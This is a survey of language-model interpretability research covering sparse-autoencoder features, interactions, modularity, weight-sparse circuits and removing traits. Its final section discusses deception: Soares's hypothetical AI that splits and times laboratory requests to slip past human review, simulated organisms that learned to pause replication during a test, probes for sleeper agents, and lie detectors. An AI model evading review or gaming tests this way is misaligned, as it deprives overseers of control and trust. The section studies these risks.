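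Language models also provide evidence. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions in a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 entries. This "meta-SAE" had only 2,304 entries and used about four of them to describe each direction. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time. However, the parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions.

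A small dictionary doesn't solve the problem either, because it misses some features. Leask and colleagues moved entries from a dictionary of 1,536 entries into one of 768. Entries unlike any in the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstruction, which means they contained new information. One such entry, for the phrase "make sure", had no counterpart in the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues concluded that no single size is likely to give a complete list of indivisible features, although they studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

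Dictionary entries for combinations can hide interactions as well as create them. Suppose a later neuron fires only for blue squares. If the dictionary has separate entries for "blue" and "square", the four-run test will show an AND interaction between them. If it has a single entry for "blue square" instead, there is only one feature to remove and no interaction to measure, even though the network is the same.

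### Features that fire together

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for features that fire on the same tokens. They scored each pair by dividing the number of tokens on which both features fired by the number on which at least one did, then grouped the features with high scores. In GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, most features belonged to no group.

Some of the groups that did form make more sense as a whole. Gemma has one feature for "some of" and another for "all of", and both fire on expressions in between. As the text changes from "many of" to "almost all of", the first feature gets weaker and the second gets stronger. Other groups seem to reflect ambiguity. Several features for the word "how" fire together when it is unclear whether the word introduces a question, as in "how are you?", or expresses a degree, as in "how tough this is".

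Two features can always fire together and still have effects that add up, so firing together is not an interaction in the sense of the four-run formula. But it does make experiments on single features harder to interpret. If a mixture of the "some of" and "all of" features stands for "many of", removing the "some of" feature may change the quantity to "all of" instead of erasing it.

The groups became fewer and smaller as the SAEs grew. Clarke and colleagues find this reassuring because it suggests that larger dictionaries have more features that can be interpreted individually. But the results of Leask and colleagues suggest another explanation. A large dictionary may have a single entry for what a small one represents with several, so fewer features would fire together even if the network combined the underlying concepts just as much.

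### Features with more than one dimension

Some concepts may not fit on a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature with several dimensions as irreducible if no choice of axes splits it into parts that vary independently or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be reducible, because a model could store them as two independent numbers. To find irreducible features, the researchers grouped SAE directions by similarity and examined what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months each lay in order around a circle.

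A circle in the activations could be a by-product that the model never uses. Engels and colleagues therefore asked three models questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, Llama 3 8B answered 29, and GPT-2 answered only 8, even though it also has the circle.

For the two models that could often do the task, the researchers trained a probe to read the day's position on the circle. Day number α, counting from 0 to 6, has the position

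(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

They then replaced this position on the circle with that of a different day. They also set the rest of the activation at that word to its average over all the questions, so that the model couldn't recover the original day from it. In early layers, this raised the right answer for the new day, relative to the right answer for the old one, almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. When they also tried positions inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answers depended on the angle. This is good evidence that the circle can carry information about the day through the calculation, but it doesn't rule out that the model normally uses other copies of that information too.

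If Monday is at (1, 0), then Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Wednesday is at (−0.22, 0.97). Someone who treated the two coordinates as separate features would find them strongly entangled. Setting Tuesday's second coordinate to zero leaves (0.62, 0), which has the same angle as Monday. Setting the first to zero instead leaves (0, 0.78), which is closer in angle to Wednesday than to Tuesday. Setting both to zero leaves the centre of the circle, which doesn't represent any day.

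Treating the circle as one two-dimensional feature removes this interaction, but not the one between the day and the number of days to add. The answer depends on both, so the model has to combine them somewhere. A dictionary could hide that interaction only by having a separate entry for each combination of day and number.

It is unclear how common such features are. Engels and colleagues found few others that they could interpret, and they don't know whether few exist or their method missed others.

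### What the dictionary leaves out

An SAE also fails to reconstruct part of each activation. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied this error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and found it surprisingly regular. A linear function of the original activation predicted 15 to 72 per cent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in its size. Larger and smaller SAEs mostly had large errors on the same tokens.

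The linearly predictable part shrinks as the dictionary grows, so it may consist largely of features that the SAE has not yet learned. In middle layers, the other part stayed about the same size as the dictionary grew, as long as the number of active features was fixed. If this trend continues, larger dictionaries will not eliminate it. A new SAE trained on this part alone reconstructed the error less well, and had less interpretable features, than one trained on the predictable part.

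The model uses both parts of the SAE's error. When the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, the model predicts text less well, and each part of the error contributes to the decline in proportion to its size. Most experimenters avoid this decline by leaving the error in place when they change a feature. But the feature may then interact with something unlabeled in the error, so that its effect varies from prompt to prompt for no apparent reason.

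### Adding products to the dictionary

A standard SAE can represent "Starbucks" with its own entry, which says nothing about how the name relates to stars or coffee. Or it can add "star" and "coffee", which gives the same result as a text that merely mentions both. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, propose a third option, which is to include products of features in the reconstruction:

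h ≈ b + Σ zᵢaᵢ + λ₂ Σ zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ zᵢzⱼzₖcᵢⱼₖ

The first two terms are the same as in an ordinary SAE, where aᵢ is the direction of feature i. The third term adds a direction bᵢⱼ for each pair of features, scaled by the product of their strengths, and the fourth does the same for triples. PolySAE learns λ₂ and λ₃, which set how much these products contribute. If "star" and "coffee" are both active, their product can add a direction for the coffee chain that neither feature has by itself.

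A dictionary with 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, too many to learn a separate direction for each. PolySAE instead computes a small number of weighted sums of the feature strengths (64, for example), squares and cubes them, and learns directions for the results. If z₁ and z₂ are the strengths of two features, squaring their sum gives z₁² + 2z₁z₂ + z₂², which includes their product. On GPT-2 small, this method adds only about 3 per cent to the SAE's parameters.

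Koromilas and colleagues then measured how well single features identify categories, such as the language of a text, the topic of a news story or the sentiment of a product review. For each category, they chose the feature whose average strength differed most between texts inside and outside the category, and trained a simple classifier on that feature alone. They scored the classifier by F1, which is high only if it finds most of the texts in the category and flags few others. Across six datasets, four models and three kinds of SAE, adding products raised the average F1 by about 8 percentage points.

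The gain was 11.7 points in GPT-2 small but only 3.3 in Gemma-2-2B, the largest model tested. With five features per category instead of one, the average gain fell to about 5.5 points and nearly vanished in Gemma. The classifiers used the strengths of individual features, not their products, so the test shows that the features themselves became better markers of these categories.

Adding products hardly changed the reconstruction error. It should have reduced the error if activations contained a lot of structure that sums can't express. The result fits better with a different division of the same content, in which the products represent some of the variation between contexts and each feature becomes more focused.

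The products seem to capture more than which features appear together. Their strength was almost unrelated to how often two features were active on the same token (correlation 0.06). GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 pairs on how well they matched the concept that the two features suggest, and gave 12 per cent of them a score above 0.9.

In a steering test on GPT-2, adding PolySAE's directions for "Canada" and "oil" made the model complete a sentence about a controversial pipeline with "Keystone XL". The corresponding directions from an ordinary SAE produced "Trans Mountain". PolySAE's directions steered the model more strongly toward the intended word than the ordinary ones in 21 of 27 such cases. But the researchers added only the two separate directions, not the direction for their product, so the test is better evidence for the quality of the single directions than for the products.

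PolySAE describes how features combine to form an activation, not how later layers use it. Suppose the later layers are affine, so they compute a score c + w·h from the activation h. With an ordinary SAE that has its own entry for "Starbucks", no features interact. With PolySAE, removing "star" or "coffee" also removes their product, so the two features have an interaction of λ₂z₁z₂⟨w, b₁₂⟩. The two cases differ only in the dictionary used to describe the same activation in the same network.

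### Parts or relations

Philosophers have a similar dispute about words. On one view, a word's meaning consists of simpler meanings, as "bachelor" seems to consist of "unmarried" and "man". On another, called holism, a word's meaning depends on its relations to many or all other words. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) asks which view language models support. Words with similar meanings lie close together in a model's activation space, which suggests holism. SAE features suggest the first view, since "king" might be a sum of features such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader".

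One argument for composition is that if an SAE can rebuild an activation from features, those features must be parts of the activation. Grindrod answers with an analogy. Suppose someone prints every English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten strips. Some strips will be identical for several words and could help rebuild any of them, but no one would think a strip was part of a word's meaning.

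Grindrod also doubts that actual SAE features look like basic meanings. Absorption produces features such as "women's names other than Lily", and large dictionaries have more entries than the language has words. In the phrase "growing grim about the mouth", from the opening of *Moby-Dick*, only four features from a small model's dictionary contributed noticeably to "growing", and most of the contribution seemed to come from a feature for forms of the verb "grow".

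The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised an older objection. If "red" consists of "coloured" plus something else, that other part should be a possible meaning by itself. But anything that distinguishes red from the other colours already seems to imply being coloured, which makes "coloured" redundant. Features that vary in strength are also hard to interpret as parts of a meaning. It is hard to say, for example, what a king with the "royal" feature at half strength would be.

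The best reply in defence of composition is that features, unlike strips of paper, have recognisable meanings and affect what the model does. They also contribute by degrees, which might explain why philosophers who looked for exact definitions found so few. Absorption and entries for combinations are reasons to distrust a particular SAE's list of parts, but they don't show that there are no parts. Newer designs reduce both problems. The Matryoshka SAE, for example, trains nested groups of features and requires the smaller groups to reconstruct the activation without the rest, which encourages their features to stay general. Grindrod accepts that better methods may help but finds that the resulting features still don't look like basic meanings.

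Steering can have many side effects, which weakens the causal part of this reply. The two views may also conflict less than they seem to. A complete table of distances between points fixes their arrangement, apart from shifting, rotating or reflecting the whole. It contains almost the same information as a list of coordinates, but it doesn't single out any set of axes. If some directions are the real parts of an activation, it must be because of how the model computes with them. SAE features are more additive than random rotations of them, which is modest evidence that some directions are special in this way.

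### How to tell the explanations apart

If the dictionary causes the interactions, they should shrink as dictionaries improve. Across the six SAEs that Ma and colleagues compared, there was no link between reconstruction and additivity. But reconstruction is a poor measure of improvement, because wider SAEs reconstruct activations better and also tend to have more absorption.

A better experiment would compare dictionaries with more and less absorption on the same model, layer and prompts. Chanin and colleagues provide a way to measure absorption. *Tree SAE* (2026), which trains SAEs to learn hierarchies of features, measures entries for combinations by how similar each feature's direction is to its nearest neighbour's. If the additivity residual fell along with these measures, much of the interaction would come from the dictionary.

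The experiment would have to use the same dictionary for every prompt and behaviour. If the score is smooth, one can always find axes for a given activation that make the mixed second derivative of every pair zero, but the next prompt will usually need different axes. The researchers would also have to check that the better dictionary doesn't simply have more entries for combinations, since those entries would lower the residual by hiding interactions.

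Another approach is to train two SAEs on the same activations from different random starting points. If a feature belongs to the network, both SAEs should learn it, and removing either version should have the same effect. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tests this on two models that process images. Li matched the features of the two SAEs by direction and removed each member of a pair separately. A pair passed if the difference between the two effects was at most half the size of the first effect.

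Between 12 and 70 per cent of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. None did when Li shuffled the matches or used an SAE with random directions. Whether the two features added nearly the same thing at the layer itself predicted the result, with errors for at most 1.3 per cent of pairs. The disagreements therefore come mostly from the dictionaries, not from later layers magnifying small differences.

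Researchers could extend this test to pairs of features in a language model. An interaction that belongs to the network should be about the same size with either dictionary. An interaction that appears with only one dictionary is more likely to come from how that dictionary divides the activation.

Some interactions don't involve a learned dictionary. Attention heads are parts of the model itself, so the strong interactions among GPT-2's heads on the IOI task can't be due to a badly trained SAE. A head may still be the wrong unit if it does several jobs. The clearest cases of interaction in the network are tasks that require the model to combine two things, such as a day and a number of days, because the two will interact in any dictionary that represents them separately.

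## How much modular structure language models have

A language model can be partly modular even if its features interact. A feature that isn't a module on its own may belong to a group that is, and many experiments would miss this because they change features one at a time. The best evidence for modularity comes from studies that find such groups and then remove, swap or combine them.

### Near-decomposability

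In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon described systems that fall between separate modules and densely connected parts. A system is nearly decomposable if it divides into groups with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups. Simon's example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each split into cubicles by thin partitions. Suppose one room has cubicles at 22 and 18 degrees, and the next room has cubicles at 14 and 10. The first room soon settles at 20 degrees and the second at 12, and much later both rooms reach 16.

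In the short run, each room behaves almost as if the other did not exist. In the long run, it depends on the other room's average temperature but not on which cubicle was warmer. Simon and the economist Albert Ando had expressed the idea mathematically in 1961:

P = P* + εC

Here P records how strongly each part affects every other part from one step to the next. P* contains only the links within groups, C contains the links between groups, and ε is a small number. If ε is zero, the groups are fully separate.

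Simon also gave a reason to expect such systems, using the example of two watchmakers who build watches with 1,000 parts. One has to start again after every interruption, while the other builds stable sub-assemblies of ten parts and loses only the one he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is 1 per cent for each part added, the first watchmaker needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. This is a weaker reason to expect groups in a language model, because training adjusts all the weights a little at a time and doesn't lose unfinished work.

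In a nearly decomposable language model, two features from the same group might interact strongly, but the effect of removing two whole groups would almost equal the sum of the effects of removing each one separately. That would make experiments much easier. For example, 300 active features form 44,850 pairs. If the features fall into 30 groups of ten, only 1,350 of those pairs lie within a group, and there are 435 pairs of groups to test.

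### The complex-systems argument

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue against trying to understand neural networks by taking them apart in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They regard networks as complex systems, whose behaviour emerges from so many interacting parts that no one should expect those parts to provide a short explanation. Weather forecasters, for example, work with pressure and temperature and don't track molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down, by finding how a network represents a whole concept across many units and learning to control that representation.

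This is a good argument against explanations that list every neuron. It is weaker against explanations in terms of groups, because a system can be both complex and nearly decomposable. Simon's examples of such systems included cells, organisms and business firms.

How modular a model is depends largely on the combined strength of the links between groups of features. With 30 groups of ten features, pairs from different groups outnumber pairs from the same group by 32 to 1. If the average link between groups is a tenth as strong as the average link within one, the links between groups still have about three times the total strength of the links within them. The links between groups may partly cancel, since some raise a score and others lower it, but this isn't guaranteed.

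Working with whole concepts doesn't avoid the problem either, since Ong and colleagues found many side effects when they steered whole behaviours.

### Separate groups for concepts and relations

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of features in Gemma-2-2B. Their prompts combined a concept with a relation, such as China with "capital city". The model had to recall facts about ten countries, translate 11 words into three languages, and transform eight verbs, for example into the past tense.

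To find the groups, the researchers took the five strongest SAE features at each token in every layer. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their strengths had a correlation above 0.9 across the prompt. They dropped features that fire on more than 1 per cent of tokens in ordinary text, and treated each connected set of the remaining features as a group. Most groups were very similar from one prompt to another. The main groups for China, for instance, were identical in questions about its capital and its currency.

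If these groups are modules, it should be possible to swap them. When the researchers removed the China group and strengthened the Nigeria group, the model answered "Abuja" when asked for China's capital. When they replaced the "capital" group with the "language" group, the model answered "Chinese". When they made both swaps, it answered "English", the official language of Nigeria.

The table shows the percentage of times the model gave the answer that matched the swap. The last row is the product of the first two, which is the rate to expect if the two swaps succeed or fail independently.

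| Group swapped | Country facts | Translation | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 96 | 75 | 48 |
| Relation | 93 | 98 | 23 |
| Both | 90 | 64 | 19 |
| Both, if independent | 89 | 74 | 11 |

For country facts, the groups behave much as modules would. The swaps also worked on prompts worded differently from those the researchers had used to find the groups. Using whole groups worked better than using only the most influential feature from each, which succeeded in 83 per cent of concept swaps, 83 per cent of relation swaps and 75 per cent of double swaps.

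In the verb task, however, swapping in the relation "synonym", "antonym" or "past tense" never produced the right word. Deng and colleagues suspect that attention heads handle such relations better than a fixed set of features can, because the right synonym depends on the verb and its context.

They also tested how confined each group's effects were by removing groups without strengthening others. Removing the country groups left accuracy at 100 per cent on other country questions and on verbs, and at 93 per cent on translation. Removing the verb groups was much less selective, lowering accuracy to 73 per cent on country facts and 64 per cent on translation.

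These results probably show the groups at their best, because the researchers chose which groups stood for each concept and relation partly by hand. They used different rules for different tasks, and merged several groups into one for translation and verbs. Also, the residual stream carries information forward from layer to layer, so the chain of highly correlated features in a group may largely be one feature that successive SAEs each find again.

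The researchers left out frequent features, but when they removed those features from the model in preliminary tests, its output became incoherent. The separable groups therefore seem to rely on features that many tasks share.

### Features for a language

Languages are a good place to look for modules because translation changes a sentence's language while keeping its meaning almost the same. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) took the same sentences in ten languages and scored each feature by its average strength in one language minus its average strength in the other nine.

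The highest-scoring features respond to the language of a passage as well as to its individual words. When a French or Korean noun followed the beginning of a Spanish sentence, it activated the Spanish feature more strongly than it did alone, and it activated the feature for its own language less strongly.

The researchers then removed the top two features for each language by subtracting each activation's component along those directions. They measured the loss, which is higher when the model gives the correct next token a lower probability. In two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, the loss rose much more on text in that language than on text in the others, though the size of the effect varied a lot between layers.

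They also compared removing two French features together with removing each one alone in Gemma-2-2B. On French text, removing both did well over the sum of the separate damages in some layers. On Spanish and Japanese text, the damage from removing both was about equal to the sum in every layer. This looks like near-decomposability, because the features within the French group interact strongly on French text but interact little in their effects on other languages.

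Removing both features together does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. This is typical of an OR, in which each feature can partly substitute for the other, though Deng, Wan and colleagues call the two features synergistic.

Part of the excess may come from using loss as the score. If the log-odds of the correct token are 3 and each removal lowers them by 2, one removal raises the loss by 0.26 and both together raise it by 1.26. When the increases in loss are small, their sum is much closer to the increase from removing both, which could explain the Japanese result, where the loss hardly changed. Repeating the comparison with logits would show how much interaction remains without this effect.

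The French group isn't fully separate from the others either. In six layers, the second French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features, and removing it could considerably impair the model's Spanish.

### Nine features that a task depends on

Hoang and colleagues found a small group that a model relies on heavily to follow rules given in its prompt. In one task, the prompt assigns a label to each set of trigger words, such as "find" for "produce" and "smell" together. The model then sees a list of words that includes one of these sets and has to give that set's label. The words and labels are arbitrary, so knowledge from training doesn't help.

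The researchers selected features that were active just before the answer on at least 90 per cent of examples and across nearly all the sets of rules. They then removed all of these features at once at that position in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, keeping the SAE's reconstruction error in place. For comparison, they removed 20 random sets of the same size, whose features were active about as often and as strongly.

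The table gives the results for three kinds of SAE. ReLU is the standard kind, TopK keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features, and Matryoshka is the nested design. Accuracy before removal was 100 per cent because the test included only examples that the model had answered correctly.

| SAE | Features removed | Accuracy without them | Average accuracy without a matched random set |
|---|---|---|---|
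| ReLU | 25 | 76.5% | 93.4% |
| TopK | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Matryoshka | 14 | 19.9% | 94.7% |

The fall to 18.4 per cent is strong evidence that these nine features matter as a group, because they were selected for how regularly they were active, not for how much removing them lowered accuracy. However, this drop is one of the largest effects in the study. Across four tasks and three SAEs, removing the selected features lowered accuracy by between 4.3 and 82.1 points, always more than removing random sets did on average. How concentrated a task appears also depends on the SAE, as the difference between ReLU and TopK shows.

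The nine features are not a module for this task alone, since four of them were also among the five features selected for a copying task with the TopK SAE. They may carry out a step that several tasks share, such as looking back through the prompt for a matching pattern. None of the features selected for these tasks were among those selected for factual knowledge about cities and countries, so there does seem to be some division of labour.

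The individual features mostly don't have constant effects on the output either. Of the 239 features selected across all tasks and SAEs, only three pushed the model's scores in one consistent direction. A feature can serve the same function in every prompt without having a fixed effect on any particular word. For example, a feature that helps with copying should raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

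### The return to single neurons

All these groups come from SAE dictionaries, but recent work finds similar structure in the network's own neurons. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features on subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. Earlier comparisons had used the output of each MLP, which mixes the contributions of many neurons. Measuring the neurons themselves reduced the number of units in a circuit about 100-fold, and a better estimate of each unit's importance closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

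About 200 neurons were then enough for the model to handle agreement almost normally when the researchers set all the others to their average values. When they set only those 200 to their averages, the model almost completely lost the ability. But a small set of neurons can still have many connections. Starting from 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed roughly 100,000 connections to recover over 80 per cent of the behaviour.

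In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90 per cent of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B had one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that does one thing when positive and another when negative has two poles. About 7 per cent of poles had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood.

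On this account, many neurons that seem to have unrelated functions began with one function and gradually took on related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy". Cammarata calls the 90 per cent figure preliminary, and it depends on how many weak activations one counts and how broadly one defines a function.

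*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. Given only a written description of a neuron, a judge model predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, but this was a fairly easy test because the passages where it didn't fire were random text.

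*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by an independent group, inneratom-ai (2026), tested 23 open models with the same limit of a 2.9 per cent rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed on each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, because the largest model has many more of them. The number also rose with size in the three other model families that don't use a mixture of experts.

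This is compatible with the claim that most neurons have one function, which inneratom-ai hasn't tested yet. It matters for modularity because 20 times as many neurons form about 400 times as many pairs.

Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. This doesn't show that each neuron has only one job, because a neuron could contribute different concepts on different occasions. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Facts were more spread out. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of them represented concepts related to that fact.

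### Why units with one meaning still interact

Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, the neurons would not be independent modules. Arora and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a group of neurons for Texas and another that promotes naming a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. On most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron from the capital-naming group changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

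Each group has a clear meaning, but neither produces "Austin" by itself. In a simplified version with only these two groups, the answer depends on both.

| Active groups | Likely answer | Score for "Austin" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Something else | 0 |
| Texas only | Texas | 0 |
| "Say a capital" only | Another capital | 0 |
| Both | Austin | 1 |

This is an AND, with an interaction of +1. Any model that combines a state with a request for its capital needs an interaction like this, even if each of its neurons has a single clear meaning. An interaction depends on what the rest of the network does with several units together, not just on what each unit means.

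A neuron's activation also depends on its context. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". It adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Earlier features determine that activation, and later layers determine what effect the added vector has. Tigges and colleagues tell a neuron's different roles apart by its interactions with other components.

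### Training a network to be modular

Developers can restrict a network's connections if ordinary training leaves too many. This changes the network itself, unlike the crosscoder penalty. Other training methods try to confine a body of knowledge to weights that someone can later delete.

In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. They started with a dense network and, after every training step, kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many units.

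They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed every other unit at its average value. On average, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that predicted text equally well. Removing only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

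One circuit decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and nine connections, where a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a single place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. It works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
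2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. The circuit is therefore closer to a nearly decomposable part than to a sealed module. Its two signals also interact, because the head needs the detector's signal to locate the mark whose type it should copy. Sparse weights leave few enough connections for a researcher to check them all, but they don't make effects additive.

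Understanding a circuit can also reveal where it will fail. One circuit in a sparse model counts how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute this average, and the model did close long nested lists with too few brackets. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability, which is some evidence that they use a similar method.

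A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in these models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as dense models of similar ability. For a network of a given size, sparser weights make circuits simpler but predictions worse. Enlarging the network without adding non-zero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They consider it unlikely that such models will ever match the most capable dense ones.

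They therefore also tried using sparse models to study dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. These results are promising but preliminary, and they come from one small dense model.

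The circuits for harder tasks were also less clean. Concepts were often spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply, as Hendrycks and Hiscott expect. The experiments by Gao and colleagues can't rule this out because they covered only small models and tasks with two possible answers.

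## Removing a whole trait or body of knowledge

Developers often want to remove a whole trait or body of knowledge from a model, such as a tendency to deceive users or knowledge of how to make a pathogen. They could delete it and keep everything else if it had its own module, but it may be made of parts that the model also needs for other purposes.

### The Deep Deceptiveness argument

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argued in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) that deception may have no part of its own. He was responding to researchers at large AI companies who thought that simply training AI systems not to deceive had a decent chance of working. His argument has five steps:

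1. To solve hard problems, an AI system needs general habits of thought, such as simplifying a problem or translating it into another form, and it has to combine them in new ways.
2. Deceiving the operators would sometimes help the system reach its goal. This is a fact about the situation, not a property of any single thought.
3. Training against deception teaches the system to avoid thoughts like the deceptive ones that came up in training.
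4. A new combination of useful habits can produce a plan that takes advantage of the fact in step 2 without including any such thought.
5. Training the system not to combine its habits in new ways would cripple it.

Soares illustrates this with an AI that sends instructions for experiments to a biology laboratory. Long instructions are delayed while the human operators review them. The system has been trained to drop any thought about avoiding review, so it keeps breaking off its analysis of the delays. A monitoring process treats this as an ordinary fault, rewrites the problem as an abstract graph, a format the system also uses for strategy games and network routing, and searches for a solution. The solution it finds is to wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen or so smaller requests first. Nothing in the search looks like deception, but the plan gets the instructions past the operators.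 Soares calls the story fanciful and doesn't expect real systems to fail in exactly this way.

The plan depends on an AND interaction, meaning it requires several habits at once. Suppose it requires three, and two useful tasks require some of the same ones.

| Habit removed | Plan to avoid review | Explaining a result to a user | Routing network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Possible | Possible | Possible |
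| Predicting how people react | Impossible | Impossible | Possible |
| Translating problems | Impossible | Possible | Impossible |
| Searching for solutions | Impossible | Possible | Impossible |

The plan depends on a combination of habits, so removing any one of them prevents it. But each removal also prevents a useful task.

Soares sees two possible solutions. One is to build a system that wouldn't benefit from deception. The other is to ensure that its habits never combine in this way, which he thinks is possible but would require understanding the system far better than anyone does now.

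An older case shows that misleading behaviour doesn't require misleading thoughts. Around 2000, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to replicate faster. His program tested each new mutant in isolation and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms, which had no thoughts to inspect, evolved to recognise the test and pause replication until it was over. When Ofria made the test harder to recognise, they evolved to speed up at random, so they passed some of the time. But the trick arose through selection over many generations, whereas the system in Soares's story has to find one through its own reasoning.

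### Is there anything to detect?

Some people who are optimistic about understanding networks also doubt that networks have a separate part for deception. In the 2023 public debate *Charbel Raphael and Lucius discuss interpretability*, the researcher Lucius Bushnaq argued that networks have short descriptions that people can recover and understand, but he did not expect to find a "lying component". A model might instead have components for predicting and dealing with people, which it can use for lying and for other things.

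*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* describes several forms that deception could take inside a language model. A single internal variable might track it, as one direction seems to track refusal in some models. Deception might also consist of simpler states with their own variables, such as a model of the user and a long-term goal, or the network might represent it in several redundant ways. Or it might have no variable at all. A chess program that searches through possible moves can rank one move above another, but the ranking comes from the whole search rather than any single part of the program.

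Critics of Soares's argument reply that the system in his story applies all its intelligence to the laboratory task and none to honesty. If honesty were also one of its goals, it could use the same habits to check its plans, including plans it had translated into another form. This is a good objection to the claim that training has to fail, but it depends on giving the system a new goal rather than removing a part. Defenders of the argument doubt that penalising deceptive thoughts would produce such a goal.

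Another reply is that deception may leave a common trace even if no separate part of the model produces it. Whatever leads a model to lie, it might represent somewhere that the statement is false, and a detector could look for that. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël (2023) said that auditing deception by looking inside models was out of reach. In a later review, he thought this was a little too strong. He was surprised by how well simple probes could detect "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave on a trigger, but wanted to know whether the probes would also work on models nobody had trained to be harmful. He also warned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things, so a feature that responds to lies doesn't necessarily show that the model is lying.

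Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested whether detectors trained on some kinds of lie work on others. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models. The lies included contradicting a fact the model had stated correctly when asked neutrally, denying an ability, giving a false account of its reasoning, and agreeing with a user's mistake. The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to detect lies, training them on half of the kinds and testing them on the other half.

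A detector's score is the chance that it rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random truthful answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Fine-tuning raised the score from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but it reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. A detector trained on models denying one ability also worked when the models denied another, but detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role play. The detectors seem to have learned what each kind of lie looks like on the surface.

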